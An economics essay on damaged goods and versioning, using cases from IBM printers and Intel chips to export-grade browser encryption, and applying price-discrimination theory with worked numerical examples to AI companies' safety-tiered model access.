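# When AI safety tiers become commercial product versions

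## How a seller can profit by making a product worse

A damaged good is a lower-priced version of a product that the seller makes by removing or disabling something in the full version, often without reducing its own costs. The standard example is IBM's LaserPrinter E, introduced in May 1990, which sold for about 60 percent of the price of the original LaserPrinter. The two machines were almost the same, but the E printed five pages a minute, while IBM (1989) had announced the original at up to ten. According to McAfee's manuscript on business strategy (2001), IBM slowed the E by adding five chips that inserted pauses in the printing. *PC Magazine*'s laboratory tested numerous units and concluded that IBM had "gone to some expense to slow the LaserPrinter in firmware".

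Tech Monitor gave a different explanation at the launch, reporting that the $1,500 E used a slower engine from the printer maker Okidata. But it also reported that owners could convert the E into the ten-page model, which fits the laboratory's account better. IBM's motive is clearer. Hewlett-Packard had just released the first laser printer to become popular with households, and IBM priced the E to match it. Cutting the price of the LaserPrinter would have given the same discount to every office that was already paying full price.

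Intel's 486DX processor included a math co-processor, a circuit for fast arithmetic on decimal numbers. According to McAfee, the early 486SX was the same chip with that circuit disabled. Tredennick (1991), writing in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, put the DX at $588 and the SX at $258. Intel also sold an upgrade for the SX at $799. Tech Monitor reported that the columnist John Dvorak had pointed out that this upgrade was a complete 486 that disabled the SX once installed. Anyone who bought the SX and upgraded later therefore paid $1,057 for roughly what DX buyers got for $588.

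The evidence of deliberate damage is weaker for the chip than for the printer. *Intel 486SX Microprocessor*, a page in Molecular Expressions' image gallery at Florida State University, says the first SX chips were DX chips that had failed their tests. Selling those chips saved money by salvaging defective parts. But Intel soon made the SX as a product in its own right, and Tredennick described all three parts as using essentially the same piece of silicon. Manufacturing cost can therefore hardly explain the $330 price gap.

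Later sellers restricted their products without adding chips. Sharp sold two DVD players in the United States that could both play European discs, but it hid the necessary button on the cheaper player's remote control under the plastic cover, so only the more expensive player appeared to have the feature. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) describes how Tesla sold cars with identical batteries at two capacities, using software to limit the cheaper ones. When drivers had to evacuate parts of Florida in 2017, the cheaper cars gained full capacity, apparently because Tesla could lift the limit remotely.

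### Price discrimination, versioning and safety tiers

Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996) was the first formal analysis of these products. It explains them as price discrimination, which means charging different buyers different prices for reasons other than cost. Stole's survey of the theory, *Price Discrimination and Competition* (2007), uses a test from the economist George Stigler, under which a firm discriminates if the ratio of two products' prices differs from the ratio of their marginal costs (the cost of supplying one more unit of each). The LaserPrinter E meets this test because it cost at least as much to build as the original but sold for 60 percent of the price.

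A seller would like to charge each buyer their willingness to pay, the most they would give for the product. Sometimes a visible trait is a good enough guide, as with student discounts. Where the seller can see no such trait, it can offer several versions of the product at different prices, so that buyers sort themselves by what they will pay. Varian (1997) calls this versioning in *Versioning Information Goods*. A damaged good is the cheap version. Versioning suits software well. Wolfram Research once sold a student version of its mathematics program Mathematica for a little over $100 and a professional version for over $500. The student version ran slowly because the company had switched off its use of the co-processor.

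AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now sell the same underlying model at several levels of restriction and give safety as the reason. A safety tier is a level of access that withholds some of a model's abilities because, the company says, they could do harm. These abilities are usually dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it.

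The company can create a restricted version without building a second model from scratch. It can put a classifier in front of the model, which is a separate AI system that flags requests in a restricted area. The company can then block flagged requests or send them to a weaker model, which is called a fallback. It can also fine-tune a copy of the model, training it further until it declines such requests. It can lift some restrictions for users who prove who they are and what they do, which is called trusted access. These safeguards sometimes block or downgrade harmless requests, which are called false positives.

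Whichever method the company picks, it ends up with a full product and a reduced one, which often cost about the same to make, much like IBM's two printers. The reduced version may prevent real harm. It may also sort customers by what they will pay, and a buyer cannot tell from the product alone which purpose the company had in mind. Sellers sometimes also aim to weaken competitors by denying or degrading something they need from the seller, which is called foreclosure. In AI, the issue comes up when a company limits what rivals may build with its model, or tries to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

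### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a program that costs nothing to copy. It has 100 professional customers and 300 ordinary users, and nobody wants more than one copy. The company can remove one function that professionals need and ordinary users seldom touch. The two groups would pay at most these amounts, in dollars:

| | Each of 100 professionals | Each of 300 ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
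| Full version | 100 | 20 |
| Reduced version | 30 | 18 |

If the company sells only the full version, it has two sensible options. It can charge 100, sell only to the professionals and earn 10,000, or charge 20, sell to everyone and earn 8,000. It charges 100, so the ordinary users go without the program, even though supplying it to them would cost the company nothing.

Now the company adds the reduced version at 18. Professionals will no longer pay 100 for the full version, because they gain nothing by paying 100 for something worth 100 to them, whereas the reduced version is worth 30 to them and buying it at 18 leaves a gain of 12. If the full version stayed at 100, all 400 customers would take the reduced version, and revenue would fall to 7,200. To keep professionals on the full version, the company must leave them a gain of at least 12, so it can charge at most 88. (At exactly 88 they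 are indifferent, and economists assume they take the full version; a price a cent lower would ensure it.) At prices of 88 and 18, the company earns 8,800 from professionals and 5,400 from ordinary users, for a total of 14,200.

Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, run the same calculation for information that can be delivered promptly or late. In their example, 40 impatient customers value prompt delivery at 100 and late delivery at 40, and 60 patient customers value them at 50 and 30. The seller earns 5,000 at the best single price and 5,400 with two versions. A seller who could tell which type each customer was would earn 7,000. For the program, the corresponding figure is 16,000, since the company would sell everyone the full version, at 100 to professionals and at 20 to the rest. It would then have no reason to damage the product, because the damaged version serves to separate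 customers the company can't otherwise tell apart.

If the company makes the reduced version worth a dollar less to professionals and keeps its price the same, it can charge a dollar more for the full version. Suppose a second cut in quality lowers the value of the reduced version to 18 for professionals and 17 for ordinary users. The company can then charge 17 for the reduced version and 99 for the full one, and earn 15,000, which is 800 more than before. Varian shows that in general the seller keeps lowering the quality of the cheap version until a further cut would lose as much revenue from that version's buyers as it would gain from the others. He quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit on railway companies that left their third-class carriages open to the weather, though roofs would have cost very little. Dupuit wrote that the company hit the poor "not because it wants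 to hurt them, but to frighten the rich".

### Which cuts pay

Many cuts to a product lose money. Suppose that removing the function halves everyone's value, to 50 for professionals and 10 for ordinary users. Ordinary users will then pay at most 10 for the reduced version. A professional would gain 40 by buying it at that price, so the company can charge at most 60 for the full version. It earns 6,000 from professionals and 3,000 from ordinary users. The total of 9,000 is less than the 10,000 it earned from professionals alone, because the discount to professionals costs 4,000 and the new customers bring in only 3,000.

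McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, works out the general condition. Let v be what a buyer would pay for the full version, λ(v) what the same buyer would pay for the reduced one, and c the cost of a copy, which is the same for both. Offering the second version pays if the ratio

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price the seller would charge if it sold only the full version. If the ratio is level or rising wherever buyers value the reduced version above its cost, the seller does best with one version. The number of buyers at each valuation matters only through the price at which one checks the ratio.

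When copies cost nothing, the ratio is the share of a buyer's value that remains after the cut. In the main example, ordinary users keep 90 percent and professionals keep 30 percent, and the cut raises profit. In the halving example, both groups keep 50 percent. McAfee proves that such a proportional cut never raises profit when the two versions cost the same, and neither does a cut that takes a fixed amount off every buyer's value. So a seller with market power does not always gain by offering a worse version for less.

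McAfee's proof deals with buyers whose valuations vary smoothly. With only two groups, a falling ratio is necessary but not quite sufficient. *Damaged Durable Goods* (Hahn, 2002) gives the exact rule for a seller who would otherwise serve only the high-value group. At zero cost, the ordinary user's value for the reduced version divided by the professional's must exceed the professionals' share of all buyers, which is one quarter here. The main example passes easily at 18/30, or 0.6, while halving fails at 0.2. A cut that left the reduced version worth 50 to professionals and 12 to ordinary users would fail narrowly, with revenue of 9,800, even though it takes proportionally more from the professionals.

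In McAfee's analysis, the ideal cut removes nothing that low-value buyers want, but makes the reduced version worth no more to other buyers than to low-value buyers. If professionals and ordinary users both valued the reduced version at 20, the company could charge 20 for it and 100 for the full version. It would then earn the whole 16,000, the same as if it could tell the two groups apart.

McAfee compared some real products with this ideal. The rule that a discount air fare must include a Saturday night stay comes close, since business travelers want to be home for the weekend and most vacationers hardly mind being away. Windows XP Home also comes close, because it lacked remote control of the machine and other features that mattered mainly on corporate networks. Microsoft Office 2003 does not fit, because its cheapest retail edition, at $399, kept the spreadsheet and the presentation program,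 which businesses use most, and left out Publisher, a layout program that a household might well want for a school announcement. McAfee concedes that the theory does little to explain that product line.

### Who gains and who loses

Deneckere and McAfee's more surprising result was that damaging a product can be a Pareto improvement, meaning that it benefits somebody and hurts nobody. This happens in the main example. Without the reduced version, the company charges 100, professionals pay the full amount the program is worth to them, and ordinary users have no program. With it, the company earns 4,200 more and each professional pays 12 less for the same program. Ordinary users pay exactly what the reduced version is worth to them, so they are no worse off. Total value, meaning what all the copies are worth to their users regardless of the prices paid, rises from 10,000 to 15,400.

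The result depends on what the company would have done otherwise. Suppose professionals value the full version at 70 instead of 100, with the other numbers unchanged. Selling only to professionals earns 7,000 and selling to everyone at 20 earns 8,000, so without a second version the company would supply the full program to all 400 customers. Versioning raises revenue to 11,200, with the reduced version priced at 18 and the full one at 58 (70 less the same gain of 12). But it brings in no new customers, and 300 people get a version worth 2 less to each of them, so total value falls from 13,000 to 12,400. The professionals bear the loss, because each pays 58 instead of 20.

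| | Revenue, one version | Revenue, two versions | Total value, one version | Total value, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 10,000 | 14,200 | 10,000 | 15,400 |
| Cut that halves every value | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Professionals value the full version at 70 | 8,000 | 11,200 | 13,000 | 12,400 |

In the halving case, a second version would raise total value by 3,000, but the company will not offer it.

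Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Policy*, ask whether a versioning scheme serves people who would otherwise go without. They also point out that versioning can cover fixed costs that a single price would not. In one of their examples, a newsletter earns 20,000 at its best single price and 20,500 in two versions. If writing it costs 20,100, nobody gets the newsletter without versioning. This is a strong argument for any product that is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, but a seller can always claim that versioning is needed to cover costs, and an outsider will often struggle to check the figures.

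Actual markets seldom divide neatly into two groups. In McAfee's model, where buyers vary smoothly, a profitable second version always increases the total number of people served. It also moves some people who would have bought the full version to the reduced one, so both effects in the table occur at once. Varian reports that a Pareto improvement is still possible with many classes of customer, but under much stricter conditions.

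Hahn considers a durable product whose seller cannot commit to keeping its price high. Once the eager customers have bought, the seller will be tempted to cut the price for everyone else, and customers who foresee this will wait. Selling a damaged version early takes the low-value buyers out of the market and makes the high price believable, provided they cannot upgrade later. This gives the seller another, less benign motive for damaging the product, because those buyers might have had the full version by waiting. In Hahn's two-period model, a buyer who waits has the full product for one period, while a buyer of the damaged version has it for two. The damage therefore leaves low-value buyers with less whenever the damaged version is worth less than half as much per period as the full one.

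### Why the seller needs market power

All these calculations assume that customers cannot get the full program elsewhere. Suppose a second company offers an equivalent program that also costs nothing per copy to produce. It can sell the full version at 17 and win over both the ordinary users who were paying 18 for the reduced one and the professionals who were paying 88. The first company has to respond, and prices fall toward cost. Once the full version sells for almost nothing, nobody has a reason to choose the reduced one. McAfee concludes that where both versions cost the same to make, a competitive market would offer only the full one, so selling a reduced version at a discount is definitely price discrimination. The inference is sound within the model, which has no third parties whom the full version could harm.

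The market power need not be large or lasting. Stole lists short-run market power among the conditions for price discrimination and notes that it can persist in industries that are open to new entrants and earn no long-run profit, as long as fixed costs keep prices above marginal cost. So the sale of two versions at two prices is poor evidence of an entrenched monopoly. A firm usually gains from price discrimination if its rivals don't change their behavior, but when all of them do it, competition may intensify enough to lower everyone's profits.

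Stole's other conditions are that the seller can separate its buyers, directly or by offering a menu of options, and that those who pay the low price cannot resell to those who face the high one. Sellers have more than once justified restrictions on resale as protecting the public. McAfee describes how airlines prohibited passengers from transferring tickets and cited government rules against terrorism, though the rules required only that passengers carry valid identification.

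In an older case, DuPont and Rohm & Haas sold the plastic methyl methacrylate as a powder for industrial use at 85 cents a pound, and as a liquid to dental laboratories, for making dentures, at $22 a pound. Bootleggers began extracting the dental formulation from the cheap powder and selling it to dentists. A licensee of Rohm & Haas suggested adding a trace of arsenic or lead to the powder so that the Food and Drug Administration would confiscate the bootleg product. An internal document called this "a very fine method of controlling the bootleg situation". Rohm & Haas apparently never did it, but spread a rumor that it had.

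## When a safety restriction is also the profitable one

A company that offers its model at a single level of restriction has to treat everyone alike. If the model finds software flaws for anyone who asks, it helps attackers, but if it always refuses, the people who repair software lose a tool and attackers may use another model. The technology vendor WWT complains in *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* that leading models now refuse to analyze malware and evidence from live attacks, while attackers work with openly available models that nobody polices. The R Street Institute adds in *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* that banks, hospitals and utilities stay exposed while they wait for the strongest tools. By contrast, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization, warns in *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*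 that some models may soon match the hacking abilities of a national government, and that giving everyone unrestricted access to them would invite serious misuse.

*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposed a tiered approach called "differential access", which means deciding who gets advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. According to IAPS's summary of the paper, developers would spread lower-risk abilities as widely as possible and release medium-risk ones in a controlled way, giving certain defenders priority.

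In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) extend the idea to AI in general and argue that access should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. Students and the public would get small, open models without registering. Researchers and businesses would get stronger models, and would have to identify themselves as the capability rises. Only vetted organizations could use the strongest models, through a service whose operator logs what they do and can cut them off. The most worrying of several measures would decide a system's tier, so a developer could not move a dangerous system to a lower tier by labeling it educational.

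Toh and Jain considered letting developers assign the tiers and preferred an independent evaluator, since nobody verifies a developer's own assignments. But even a regulator with no commercial interest could draw up tiers that closely resemble pricing tiers. Toh and Jain list defense, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure as uses for the top tier, and those fields contain some of the customers best able to pay.

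### Why hazard and willingness to pay overlap

Dual-use abilities are often useful mainly to specialists. Few households need to know how to break into a server, but security firms sell that knowledge, and criminals can make money from it too. A company that removes the ability to find security flaws from its general version for safety reasons therefore removes what professionals value most, while leaving ordinary users nearly everything they use. This restriction can meet McAfee's condition for profitably removing a feature even if nobody at the company considered price.

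The earlier example of 100 professionals and 300 ordinary users fits this case if the removed function is flaw-finding. The full version is again worth 100 to a professional and 20 to an ordinary user, while the reduced version is worth 30 to a professional and 18 to an ordinary user.

Suppose the company sells the full version only to customers who prove that they are professionals. Verification is voluntary, so a professional can stay anonymous and buy the general version at 18. The company therefore still cannot charge more than 88 for the full version. It earns 14,200, the same as without verification, because ordinary users would not pay 88 for something worth 20 to them anyway. But verification does exclude an attacker who is willing to pay 88, and the price alone would not.

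Professionals get verified and pay more only because the general version doesn't find flaws. In line with this, WWT describes the refusals and then urges security teams to apply to Anthropic's and OpenAI's verification programs.

Any trouble the check causes buyers reduces the company's revenue. McAfee treats grocery coupons as a kind of damaged good because shoppers must spend time finding them to get the discount, and those whose time is worth most tend not to bother. Verification instead burdens buyers of the expensive version. If each professional would pay 10 to avoid the time and paperwork of applying, the company can charge only 78, and its revenue falls to 13,200. A company interested only in money would want an easy check. A slow and intrusive one is harder to explain as price discrimination, though it may just be badly run.

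Degrading the product would instead reduce the company's earnings if it could identify every buyer and prevent resale, which allows what McAfee (2006), in *£ecture$ on Pri¢ing*, calls direct price discrimination. The company would then earn the full 16,000 by selling everyone the full version. If it withheld flaw-finding from ordinary users, they would pay 18 instead of 20, and it would earn 15,400, which is 600 less.

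Some of the defenders the safety case favors have little money. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions open-source maintainers, small organizations and local governments that may lack the tools and expertise of richer institutions. A 2026 commentary in Lawfare similarly criticizes the access programs at Anthropic and OpenAI for lacking a concrete strategy to build up defenses at the organizations that need help most.

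Suppose a volunteer who maintains widely used software can pay only 20. If the company can confirm that this person is a volunteer, it earns 2 more by selling them the full version at 20 than the general version at 18. If it can't, professionals will pose as volunteers to avoid paying 88. The company then has a commercial reason to exclude people whom a safety policy would include.

### A restriction that loses money

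The dangerous functions are not always the ones professionals will pay extra for. Suppose the dangerous function is detailed advice about medicines, which ordinary users want constantly and professionals rarely need. Removing it leaves a version worth 95 to professionals and 5 to ordinary users.

The company can charge ordinary users at most 5 for the restricted version. A professional would gain 90 from it at that price, so the company can charge at most 10 for the full version. Ordinary users would also pay 10 for the full version, but they cannot pass the check. The company earns 1,000 from professionals and 1,500 from ordinary users. The total of 2,500 is a quarter of what it would earn by selling the full version to professionals alone, so no seller would choose this limit for profit.

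| What the company sells | Price of full version | Price of restricted version | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version only | 100 | none | 10,000 |
| Flaw-finding withheld, voluntary verification | 88 | 18 | 14,200 |
| Flaw-finding withheld, every buyer identified | 100 | 18 | 15,400 |
| Full version for all, every buyer identified | 100 and 20 | none | 16,000 |
| Medical advice withheld, voluntary verification | 10 | 5 | 2,500 |
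| Medical advice withheld, every buyer identified | 100 | 5 | 11,500 |

A company that considered medical advice too dangerous for the public would be tempted to withdraw the public version. If it kept selling that version at 5, it would give up 7,500, which would be good evidence that it was not trying to sort its customers.

An outsider can learn little about a company's motives from seeing that it withholds flaw-finding, even knowing that the restriction is profitable. A company worried about attackers would withhold it, and so would a company interested only in revenue.

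### Other motives for the same restriction

A company might also withhold flaw-finding for reasons unrelated to safety or sorting customers. When it can identify every buyer, the restriction costs it 2 per ordinary user. Any side benefit worth more than that makes the restriction profitable again, so a company that appears to be giving up money may be gaining it elsewhere.

Computing capacity is one such benefit. Searching a large program for flaws can take a lot of computing, and a company short of chips may want to reserve them for the customers who pay most. If the computing for this function would cost more than 2 per ordinary user, withholding it from them saves money. At least part of the price gap then reflects cost rather than price discrimination.

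Even with a direct test, it can be hard to tell whether a cheaper service is worse because capacity is limited or because the seller deliberately damaged it. Several consultants told McAfee that FedEx held back second-day packages so that customers who wanted next-day delivery would not risk the cheaper service. McAfee mailed next-day and second-day packages together from Pasadena to four destinations. According to FedEx's records, three of the second-day packages waited a day in Los Angeles and then made the journey in one day. McAfee called the results mixed because the fourth package arrived early. The delays suggest deliberate damage, but a courier that simply loaded urgent packages first might have produced the same records.

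Legal liability works similarly. If the company expects to pay an average of more than 2 in damages per ordinary user with the full version, it will withhold the function. This motive is close to safety, since the company prevents harm to avoid paying for it. But a company motivated only by liability would neglect harms that victims cannot trace to its model, and might block harmless answers that could still lead to a lawsuit.

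The company may also want to weaken rivals. A security start-up and a criminal can send a model very similar requests, and a classifier that blocks both protects any security product the company sells from competition. This could amount to foreclosure if the start-up had no good alternative.

Finally, when a company announces that its model is too dangerous for general release, it also advertises how capable the model is. If the publicity raised the full version's value to professionals from 100 to 110, the company could charge 98 instead of 88 and earn another 1,000.

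A company can have several of these motives at once. Its security staff, lawyers and sales team may each support the same restriction for a different reason.

### How a sincere limit becomes worth keeping

Suppose the company restricted flaw-finding purely for safety. Once it charges more for the full version, the restriction also increases its revenue. The danger may later pass, perhaps because defenders have repaired the flaws that the model could find. If the company then concludes that the model is safe to release and lifts the restriction, it goes back to selling one version, and its revenue falls by 4,200, from 14,200 to 10,000.

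It will seldom be obvious that a restriction is no longer needed. IAPS points out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that developers design their access programs without a full view of the threats, whereas the US government also has classified intelligence. Employees who propose lifting the restriction must defend an uncertain judgment about risk and a certain loss of revenue, while those who propose keeping it need only point to the uncertainty, so the restriction can outlast its purpose even if everyone is honest.

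The company can lose money by making its safeguard more accurate. Suppose the general version is worth only 30 to professionals, partly because its classifier blocks many harmless requests. Engineers then build a classifier that blocks the same dangerous requests but very few harmless ones. The general version is now worth 60 to professionals and 20 to ordinary users.

The company can raise the price of the general version from 18 to 20, which brings in another 600. But a professional would now gain 40 by buying that version, so the company must cut the price of the full version from 88 to 60, which loses 2,800. Its revenue falls by 2,200 to 12,000, even though the general version is better and the public is just as safe as before.

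McAfee gives a general condition for comparing two cuts, λ and μ, when either would be profitable. Let F(x) be the share of buyers who value the full version at less than x. Then λ earns more than μ if

(λ(x) − μ(x)) × (1 − F(x))

falls as x rises. Here λ is the product with the crude classifier and μ the product with the accurate one. For ordinary users, the crude classifier leaves 2 less value, and everyone values the full version at least as much as they do, so the expression is −2. For professionals it leaves 30 less value, and they make up a quarter of all buyers, so the expression is −7.5. It falls, and the crude classifier earns more. McAfee's theorem assumes that valuations vary smoothly, but this two-group example follows the same pattern.

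Competition limits the incentive to leave false positives uncorrected. If a rival sells an equally capable model with fewer false positives, professionals can switch to it, which gives the company a commercial reason to improve its classifier. The incentive is strongest where customers have no comparable alternative.

### A safety law as a tool of price discrimination

In the denture case, Rohm & Haas also considered making its cheap industrial plastic hazardous so that a safety law would keep it out of dentures. Berge (1946) quotes letters about the plan in *Cartels*. Berge headed the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice and was a fierce critic of such companies, but the letters leave little doubt about the plan's purpose. He puts the price to dental users at $45 a pound, higher than the $22 in the earlier account.

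The licensee, the Vernon-Benshoff Company of Pittsburgh, wrote to Rohm & Haas on March 15, 1940. It had already asked a chemist for an additive that would interfere with the bootleggers' processing, but the chemist could not think of one that would leave the powder usable for industrial customers. Vernon-Benshoff thought the food and drug regulations so strict that a trace of the right substance in the industrial powder, too little to affect molding or anyone's health, might be enough to get bootleg dentures confiscated. It mentioned a millionth of one percent of arsenic or lead. The manufacturers would leave the substance out of the powder they sold for dentures.

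Rohm & Haas replied to the licensee on March 21, in the letter that contains its approving remark about controlling "the bootleg situation." The company promised to investigate whether the law covered denture materials and to ask its development department whether a suitable ingredient existed. Berge confirms that the companies never put the suggestions into effect.

The plan came close to McAfee's ideal cut, because industrial buyers would have lost nothing and dentists could no longer have used the cheap powder without legal risk. DuPont looked for a similar cut in a pigment that worked in both paints and textiles, because selling it cheaply to textile makers would have threatened the high prices of textile dyes. According to Berge, in June 1940 DuPont and another manufacturer, General Aniline Works, discussed additives that would weaken cotton or make cloth irritate the skin. They thought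 grit was too risky because it would also have caused trouble for paint makers.

Adding a contaminant can also serve an honest purpose. McAfee describes how Brazil mixed a little gasoline into ethanol fuel to stop people from drinking it.

The denture plan differs from an AI safety tier because Rohm & Haas would have created the hazard, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help attackers whatever its developer's motives. But officials could not have discovered the plan by testing the product. If Rohm & Haas had gone ahead, a laboratory would have found arsenic or lead in a bootleg denture, and the government would have had a genuine safety reason to confiscate it.

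## Export-grade encryption and the certificates that unlocked it

Rohm & Haas only considered using a safety law to protect its prices, but in the 1990s a security law split web browsers into versions with strong and weak encryption, and a few companies made money from the difference for more than fifteen years. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide messages from American intelligence agencies. It restricted exports under an arms law until 1996, and then through the Department of Commerce.

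Netscape and Microsoft, which made the leading browsers, each responded by releasing two editions. The domestic edition could encrypt traffic with 128-bit keys, while the export edition was limited to 40-bit keys at first and then 56-bit ones. Nvidia later took a similar approach when it built weaker AI chips for export.

### What the key lengths mean

A key here is a secret number that a browser and a website share for one session. Somebody who records the encrypted traffic can try keys until one produces readable text. A 40-bit key consists of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2^40 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion, and each additional bit doubles that number. The table shows how long it takes to try every key. On average, a search finds the right one after trying half of them.

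| Key length | Possible keys | At a million keys per second | At a trillion keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,300 years | 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | 10^19 years |

A home computer in 2004 could test about a million keys per second, and specialized machines were far faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent $250,000 on a machine that could break a 56-bit key. So 40-bit encryption stopped a casual snoop but not an intelligence agency, which suited the government. It also failed to stop a well-equipped criminal. Trying every 128-bit key is hopeless at any speed in the table.

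### How a certificate switched on strong encryption

Some foreign users needed better protection than export-grade encryption, and online banking was the usual example. The University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography* explains that Netscape and Microsoft therefore included strong encryption code in their export browsers but disabled it by default. This made the export browser a little like Intel's 486SX, which also contained a better component that was switched off.

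A special certificate switched it on. A certificate is a file in which a company called a certification authority vouches for a website's identity, and a site needs one to offer encrypted connections that browsers trust. Microsoft called its system server-gated cryptography (SGC), and Netscape had a similar one called International Step-Up. The process took four steps:

1. The export browser contacted the website and offered only weak encryption.
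2. The website sent its certificate.
3. The browser checked that the certificate carried a special mark and came from an authority on a short built-in list.
4. If it did, the browser restarted the negotiation and offered 128-bit encryption.

The visitor didn't have to do anything. The extra money bought permission to use encryption code already on the visitor's computer. The certificate contained no encryption code, and a domestic browser could use 128-bit keys with an ordinary certificate.

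According to *Understanding Server Gated Cryptography* (Baily, 2004), the authorities had to sign contracts promising to issue these certificates only to authorized users such as banks. But the export limit on encryption was easy to get around. *VeriSign OK'd for strong-crypto exports* (Cook, 1999) mentions Fortify, a program that patched the export edition of Netscape to use 128-bit encryption everywhere. The limit therefore mainly affected people who didn't modify their browser.

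### Who could buy one, and at what price

VeriSign, the leading certification authority, introduced its version, the Global Server ID, in 1997. In its IPO prospectus, VeriSign (1998) listed the permitted buyers as US corporations, along with American and foreign banks that the Department of Commerce had approved, and said that nobody else was selling such certificates commercially. In March 1999 the government also let VeriSign sell to online merchants, health care and insurance organizations, and the overseas subsidiaries of US companies (InternetNews, *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates*).

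The price then started at $895 a year. Cook, who worked for the rival firm C2Net, said VeriSign's ordinary certificate cost $349 and attributed the difference to the built-in list. The browsers had included VeriSign's credentials for over a year. A competitor would have had to ask each visitor to install new ones, and few online shops wanted to put customers off like that.

Higher costs are unlikely to explain much of the $546 gap. VeriSign had to confirm that the government allowed a customer to have the special certificate, but it checked the identity of every business that bought a server certificate. In 1998 both kinds also came with the same warranty of up to $100,000. This looks like price discrimination, but it was unusual because VeriSign collected the premium after the government had ordered the encryption weakened and the browser makers had weakened it.

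The approved customers included banks and insurers, which clearly needed strong encryption and had plenty of money to pay for it, so a list drawn up for security reasons also helped identify customers who could be charged more. By December 1999 Thawte, another certificate authority, was promoting a similar "SuperCert". Broiles (1999), in *Thawte "SuperCerts"*, observed that both companies had used the government's modified rules to charge merchants extra.

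### The premium after 2000

The US government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and browser makers soon stopped shipping editions with weak encryption. By mid-2000, according to VeriSign's *Securing Your Web Site For Business* (2000), almost any organization in the world could buy a Global Server ID. The exceptions were people on a US government blacklist and customers in nine places, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

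At first the certificate was useful because more than half of internet users had an export browser. Replacing those browsers took a few years. Baily estimated that by January 2004 about 85 percent of browsers in use had come with strong encryption and about 10 percent had been upgraded to it, leaving about 5 percent without it.

Competition drove down the price of ordinary certificates. Keith (2001), in *secure certs*, reported buying one from GeoTrust for $99 and installing it within two minutes. The certificate gave 128-bit encryption to any browser that supported it. Walker (2005), in *Verisign's 128 bit SSL Certs $995?*, found ordinary certificates at $89 to $130 and asked other web developers whether VeriSign's certificate was worth the extra $865.

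The best evidence on the premium compares two certificates from the same seller. Cook gives one such pair for 1999. For May 2009, VeriSign's web pages *Secure Site Pro* and *Secure Site* cover the SGC and ordinary versions, and a VeriSign price list covers "extended validation" certificates, which involve a stricter identity check. The security software company Symantec bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010, and Expedited Security's *Symantec stopped upselling IE5 support in 2015* (2021) records its prices in May 2015.

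| Date and type of certificate | With SGC | Without SGC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999, standard | $895 | $349 | $546 |
| May 2009, standard | $995 | $399 | $596 |
| May 2009, extended validation | $1,499 | $995 | $504 |
| May 2015, extended validation | $1,199 | $699 | $500 |

The standard SGC certificate cost about two and a half times as much as the ordinary one in both 1999 and 2009, although in 2009 hardly anyone still had a browser that needed it.

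Part of the later price difference paid for extras. By 2009 the SGC version came with express delivery and a $250,000 warranty instead of a $100,000 one. E-Commerce Times' *VeriSign Announces New E-Commerce Services* describes how VeriSign began adding such extras soon after the 1999 expansion. There is also little price evidence for the years in between, and list prices don't show how many customers paid them. But the sellers put SGC at the center of their sales material, so they clearly still thought it was worth advertising.

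### What the sellers told buyers

In its 2000 guide, VeriSign called the Global Server ID "a septillion times more secure than any other product". 128-bit keys do outnumber 40-bit keys by more than a septillion (10^24) to one, but the same guide explained that VeriSign's ordinary certificate also gave 128-bit encryption to visitors with a domestic browser. The guide recommended 40-bit encryption as strong enough for most internal networks and "lower-volume Web sites". A thief can spend as much with a card number stolen from a small shop as with one stolen from a large shop, so this advice makes more sense as a way to sort customers by budget than by risk.

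By 2005 VeriSign was telling buyers, in a statement Walker quotes, that its SGC certificates gave strong encryption to over 99.9 percent of website visitors. To judge the offer, buyers also needed to know how many visitors would have strong encryption without it. If Baily's estimate was right, about 95 percent already did at the start of 2004, and the share was rising. VeriSign's sales page that December, *Buy SSL Certificates*, marked the SGC version "Recommended".

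VeriSign's *SGC*, a 2009 page for buyers, opened with a list of customers who needed the strongest encryption, including anyone who accepted card payments or whose reputation depended on keeping information private. Further down, VeriSign named the browsers that SGC helped: export editions of Internet Explorer older than version 5.5, export editions of Netscape up to version 4.72, and copies of Windows 2000 shipped before March 2001 that nobody had updated. It also mentioned that up-to-date browsers could get 256-bit encryption with any of its certificates. A careful reader could have worked out that the more expensive certificate was probably unnecessary, but many buyers weren't specialists and might have stopped at the opening list.

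A bank with a million customers might reasonably have paid a few hundred dollars in 2004 to protect the last 5 percent of them. But those customers faced greater risks than short keys. Baily counted sixteen critical updates for Internet Explorer 5.01 alone, and an attacker could use a hole in the browser instead of breaking the encryption. In a discussion among Firefox developers, Markham (2009, *Server Gated Cryptography*) concluded that any company still using SGC to win customers was either spreading fear or promoting insecure browsers.

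Symantec was still using almost the same list of customers in May 2015. When Expedited Security visited Symantec's website with Internet Explorer 5, one of the browsers that SGC was meant to help, the site didn't display properly and soon blocked the visitor's address as a suspected attacker.

Browser makers, rather than regulators or sellers, finally made SGC worthless. Google's Chrome began to require certificates signed with a newer method that the browsers needing SGC could not read, so a website could no longer support both with one certificate. Kinamo's *Should I buy an SGC SSL certificate?* (2016), a reseller's help page last updated that January, still described SGC versions as selling for up to 50 percent more.

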